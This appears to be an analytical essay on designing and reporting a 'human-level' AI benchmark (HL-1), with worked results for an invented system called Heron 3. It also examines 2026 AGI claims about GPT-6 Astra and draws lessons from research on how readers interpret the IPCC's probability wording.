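| Aggregation rule | Average the tasks within each faculty, then require a pass in every faculty | One overall average would let brilliant reasoning hide an inability to learn. |
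| Threshold | The 25th percentile of the reference group, with the whole 95% range at or above it | At the median, only about one person in eleven would pass. |
| Judge | Nine examiners with no financial ties to AI companies, who publish their reasons | The developer would profit from a pass. |
| Date | Tests run from 5 to 30 October 2026; the verdict lapses after a year, or when the model or harness changes | A permanent verdict would cover later versions that nobody had tested. |
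| Revision rule | New tasks every year; any other change gets a new version number and applies only to later tests | Changing the rules after each pass could stop any system from ever qualifying. |
| What a pass would not show | That the system is conscious, thinks like a person, is safe, or can do a particular job or any physical task | Without this list, readers would have to guess how far the verdict reaches. |

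HL-1 requires at least the 25th percentile in all ten faculties, which is stricter than it may look because most people are weak at something. If scores follow a bell curve and every pair of faculties has a correlation of 0.5 in people, only about three people in ten would pass. For half of all people to pass, the threshold would have to be about the 14th percentile.

The tests would also be expensive. Ten faculties, each with 40 tasks in three variants, make 1,200 items. At two minutes per item, each participant needs 40 hours, and paying 1,000 participants $25 an hour costs $1 million. A week of testing would at least let the testers check on Friday what participants remember from Monday.

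The last row matters because a model that scores well on tests may not do a job well. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, not even the two that lead Epoch's index of AI capabilities.

### Results for one invented system

Heron 3 takes the whole test twenty times, and the examiners average its scores. Each number in the table is the percentage of a group that Heron 3 outscores. The first column of results uses HL-1's reference group, and the other two show the results with other reference groups.

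| Faculty | HL-1's group (95% range) | All adults | University graduates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | 46 (41–51) | 62 | 27 |
| Generation | 90 (87–93) | 95 | 78 |
| Attention | 63 (58–68) | 77 | 43 |
| Learning | 19 (15–23) | 32 | 8 |
| Memory | 58 (53–63) | 73 | 38 |
| Reasoning | 88 (85–91) | 94 | 75 |
| Metacognition | 37 (32–42) | 53 | 20 |
| Executive functions | 55 (50–60) | 70 | 35 |
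| Problem solving | 93 (90–95) | 97 | 84 |
| Social cognition | 71 (66–76) | 83 | 52 |

Heron fails because its whole range for learning, 15 to 23, is below 25, and under HL-1 the other nine results cannot make up for that.

HL-1 also allows a third verdict, "undecided", for a system that doesn't pass but whose 95% range isn't entirely below the threshold in any faculty. Suppose a system is truly at the 30th percentile in every faculty, and each measurement has a typical error of 2.3 points. Its 95% range then extends about 4.5 points either way, so it has to measure at least 29.5 to pass a faculty. It has about a 59% chance of passing each faculty but less than a 1% chance of passing all ten, if the errors are independent. Calling that system a failure would be wrong, so the examiners should test it again with more people and more runs. The rule is strict to prevent false passes. A system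 truly below the threshold in even one faculty has at most a 2.5% chance of passing.

The ranges cover only chance in who joined the sample and variation in Heron's answers between runs. Burnell and colleagues list two further sources of uncertainty, the quality of the tasks and whether they measure the intended faculty. If HL-1's learning tasks mostly tested reading speed, a sample of a million people would give a very precise measurement of reading speed rather than learning.

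Changing only the reference group can change Heron's result. "All adults" adds people over 64 and those who left school early. Suppose this lowers the average by 0.4 standard deviations in every faculty and leaves the spread unchanged. Heron's percentile for learning then rises to 32, with a range of 26 to 37, and Heron passes with the same answers. Suppose instead that the group consists of university graduates, who average 0.5 standard deviations above HL-1's group. Heron then fails in metacognition as well as learning, and its result for perception is undecided. The second comparison is more relevant to an employer deciding whether Heron could do graduates' work.

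The average of Heron's ten percentiles is 62. If HL-1 changed only its aggregation rule and applied its threshold to that average, Heron would pass easily, and it would still pass if the threshold were 50.

The aggregation rule has the larger effect here. Changing the reference group let Heron pass only because its learning score was already close to the threshold. If Heron had been at the 5th percentile for learning, it would have reached only about the 11th among all adults and still failed. Under averaging, Heron would have passed even with a zero for learning, which would have lowered its average by less than two points.

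### One result in a paper, a newspaper and a rule

| | Accurate version | Misleading version | Field omitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence in an abstract | "On HL-1 (version 1, October 2026), Heron 3 met the 25th-percentile threshold for adults with upper secondary education in nine of ten faculties but not in learning (19th percentile, 95% range 15–23), and therefore failed." | "Heron 3 met the human-level threshold in all ten faculties." | Reference group. This is true only in comparison with all adults. |
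| Headline and first sentence | **AI model fails "human-level" test on learning.** "Heron 3 outscored at least a quarter of adults with a secondary education in nine kinds of thinking, but fewer than a fifth at learning new things." | **AI now smarter than most people, test finds.** "Heron 3 beat 62% of adults across ten mental abilities." | Aggregation rule. The 62 is an average of ten percentiles, which HL-1 does not use. |
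| Clause for a regulator | "The provider may not advertise Heron 3 as 'human-level' until an HL-1 panel has passed the version on sale, with the memory and tools that customers get." | "The provider may not advertise Heron 3 as 'human-level' until one of its systems has passed HL-1." | System and harness. A pass by an unreleased model would cover a weaker product. |

The accurate headline is as short as the misleading one. It gives the verdict and the ability that decided it, and the next sentence says which people the system was compared with. The other details can go further down the article or in a link. A regulator can leave out less, because the company will interpret the clause in whatever way suits it.

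### The September 2026 claims, field by field

The claims Huang and Brockman made about GPT-6 Astra leave most of these fields empty. OpenAI's score on the ARC-AGI-3 puzzles, released at the same time, fills more of them but was not a claim of AGI.

| Field | Huang | Brockman | OpenAI's ARC-AGI-3 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| System | Astra | Possibly Astra | Astra |
| Harness | Not stated | Not stated | OpenAI's own, in a footnote |
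| Abilities covered | Not stated | Computer use, as a possible sign | Unfamiliar puzzle games |
| Reference group | Not stated | Not stated | ARC Prize's human testers |
| Required reliability | Not stated | Not stated | None; best score at any effort setting |
| Threshold for AGI | Not stated | Not stated | None claimed |
| Judge | Huang | Brockman, who left it to the reader | ARC Prize, which did not claim AGI |

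Fox Business reported Huang's claim under the headline *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'* (Revell, 2026). The headline is accurate because it attributes the claim to Huang, but readers still can't tell what would make the claim false.

OpenAI says in the notes to its launch post that its scores are the highest from any effort setting. This hardly matters for ARC-AGI-3, where every setting scored above 96% in a similar harness, but it can inflate scores on other benchmarks. If six settings were equally good and each score had a typical error of 3 points, the best of the six would be nearly 4 points too high on average.

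To find evidence that the two men had not supplied, AGI Society compared Astra against earlier proposed tests. These include Turing's imitation game and the Lovelace Test, which requires a machine to create something that its designers cannot explain from how they built it. For both, the entry under Astra's results is "Prior GPT evidence", meaning the evidence comes from earlier models. HL-1 would not count this as a result for Astra, even though a newer model can reasonably be expected to do at least as well. In Jones and Bergen's experiment, changing the prompt halved how often people took the same model for a human, so nobody should assume that Astra would pass without testing it.

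AGI Society also lists Astra's scores on recent benchmarks, from 41.4% on AutomationBench to 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath. Only ARC-AGI-3 comes with a human figure, so a reader cannot tell whether 41.4% on AutomationBench is better or worse than people would do. Astra was not directly tested on other abilities that researchers have proposed as part of general intelligence. The comparison is good evidence that Astra is capable in several fields, but whether it is AGI remains open because both test results and a definition of AGI are lacking.

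The consulting firm Forrester did state a definition. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* applied a standard that the firm had published 13 months earlier, which requires AI to be effective within a specific domain and under close supervision. Nobody can therefore accuse Forrester of lowering the standard for Astra. But most people would call a system narrow if it works in one domain under supervision, so Forrester's claim could be true and still hardly contradict people who say AGI hasn't arrived.

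### Why the Navier–Stokes proof does not count for Astra

Two days after Huang's post, OpenAI announced that AI agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics. The agents proved that, under the standard equations, a smoothly moving fluid can reach unlimited speed in a finite time. This was welcome news for people defending the AGI claims, but the proof came from a different system than the one those claims were about.

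According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the agents ran on an internal model "significantly more capable than GPT‑6 Astra". The group that found the proof had about 10,000 agents working at once, and found it 88 hours after the first agents launched. Astra then took 17 hours to convert the proof into a form that a computer can check and to verify it.

Astra deserves credit for its work in those 17 hours, because formalising proofs is one of the ten tasks in Marcus and Brundage's bet and this was a difficult example. The discovery of the proof does not show whether Astra could have found it. Astra might have done so with the same resources, but OpenAI does not report any such attempt.

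The harness also matters. The agents could run code and read a stored copy of the internet. OpenAI's staff moved agents over from other problems, gave them the solution to a related problem, and passed useful ideas between groups. The agents generated about 130 billion tokens while solving Navier–Stokes. The internal model has no public price, but at Astra's list price of $50 per million output tokens, those tokens would cost $6.5 million, or 6,500 times HL-1's limit for a complete run. The proof is no less impressive as mathematics, but it was produced by a large, expensive and partly human-directed group of agents.

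The Quanta Magazine headline *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* credits only "AI". The article's first sentence adds that the agents ran on an advanced model that is not available to the public, so a reader who gets that far won't confuse that model with Astra.

### Whether standard wording changes what readers understand

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, has tried to give vague words fixed meanings. In its reports, "very likely" means a probability above 90% and "likely" means one above 66%, and every report includes a table of these definitions. Experiments on how readers interpret this wording are the best available evidence on whether they would understand "human-level" as defined.

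Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, recruited 223 volunteers from the University of Illinois community. The volunteers read 13 sentences based on an IPCC report, estimated the probability that the report's writers had intended in each, and gave the lowest and highest values it could have. One group had no guidance, while another could click a button to see the IPCC's table at any time. The table below shows how many people in each of these groups gave a range that lay entirely within the IPCC's.

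| Phrase | Official meaning | No guidance | Table available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely | Over 90% | 3.1% | 6.0% |
| Likely | Over 66% | 7.7% | 16.4% |
| Unlikely | Under 33% | 9.2% | 23.9% |
| Very unlikely | Under 10% | 4.6% | 7.5% |

Giving people the table roughly doubled the share of correct ranges across these four phrases, from 6.1% to 13.5%, which is still low. The scoring was strict, since a range counted as wrong if either end fell outside the official limits, but people's best single estimates were also too close to 50%. Readers also often ignore definitions in a separate table, as *Verbal Probabilities* (2019) notes.

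Putting the number in the sentence works better. In a later experiment, with almost 11,000 valid responses in 17 languages, some people could consult the table and others saw the number beside the phrase every time, as in "very likely (greater than 90%)". Budescu (2016), in *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports*, reports that the second group came significantly closer to the intended meanings, distinguished the phrases better, and agreed more across languages.

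Even so, only 40% of the people who saw the numbers gave matching percentages, Verma, Howgego and Padma reported on the news site SciDev.Net. Budescu suggested that some participants could not keep their own views about the climate out of their answers. Strong opinions about AI may similarly affect how people read a test result.

Another remedy is to change the definition to fit the readers. Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2015), in *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*, asked Americans what they meant by each phrase and drew new ranges from the answers. "Very likely" then started at 65% or 75%, depending on the method. Among British and Australian readers, 40 to 50% of estimates fell within the new ranges, compared with 25 to 27% for the IPCC's ranges. Some of the improvement reduces precision, because a "very likely" that covers 65% to 100%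 is easier to interpret correctly but less informative.

For HL-1, the experiments support writing "outscored at least a quarter of adults with a secondary education" wherever the result appears, instead of defining "human-level" once in an appendix. The benefit would probably be modest. A probability can be stated in one number, but an HL-1 result has twelve fields, too many for one sentence. The reference group and the weakest ability should come first, since either changing the group or averaging the weakest score with the others reversed Heron's verdict.

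Before adopting the term "human-level", the benchmark's designers should also ask ordinary readers what they think it means. If most readers think it means "can do whatever I can do", an official definition based on the 25th percentile will mislead them, however carefully the designers publish it. Having only one definition would also help. Ho and colleagues found that American and British intelligence agencies, which work closely together, gave different numerical meanings to every phrase on their lists.

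### Headlines, training to the test, and "human-like"

Some headlines will drop the qualifications whatever the specification requires. The examiners can make this less likely by publishing their own headline and first sentence, which a journalist short of time may well use. They can also avoid producing an overall score like Heron's "62%", which came from averaging the ten percentiles. Newspapers will then have no total to misquote at first, but someone else will soon calculate one. A reporter who hears a claim like Huang's can ask who the system was compared with and on what tasks.

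Developers will also train their systems to do well on HL-1. Keeping the tasks secret and replacing them every year helps, but comparing scores on old and new tasks is more useful. OpenAI made a similar comparison for hacking. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which uses known software flaws, but it might have seen material about those flaws in training. OpenAI therefore built a second version from flaws of the previous three months, and Astra scored 39% on it. The older GPT-5.6 Sol dropped from 78.5% to 5.5%. The new flaws may have been harder, so the drop does not measure how much the models had memorised. But it shows that a system with a perfect score on old questions can do much worse on new ones. Astra still had a large lead over the older model on the new version.

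*How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence* proposes a stronger defence, in which the judge may design any task and does not reveal it to the AI beforehand. Developers could then prepare only by making the system good at many things. But two judges will invent tasks of different difficulty, so one system may pass and a better one fail. HL-1 could reserve a few tasks in each faculty for the examiners to invent, and give the same ones to the human participants. No set of tasks will satisfy everyone. Walsh told Information Age that the "general" in AGI probably means there will never be a single test for it, and an HL-1 result shows only whether a system passed that particular test.

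The third objection is that people will read "human-level" as "human-like". This is a fair complaint, because equal scores can come from very different methods. Astra beat the human baseline on ARC-AGI-3 with its maker's harness, but ARC Prize found that it tracked the games in its own algebraic shorthand, with notes such as "P=(24,20), empty, facing west", which few people do when they play.

The confusion could do practical harm. A supervisor who thinks of a system as a kind of person will look for mistakes where a person would make them, in long and messy cases, and may approve a simple case that the system got wrong. HL-1's list of what a pass would not show addresses this, but few people will read it. It would be safer to leave "human-level" off the certificate and print what the examiners measured: "scored at or above the 25th percentile of adults with a secondary education in all ten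 abilities tested". Advertisers would much prefer "human-level", which is some evidence that the phrase suggests more than the test shows.
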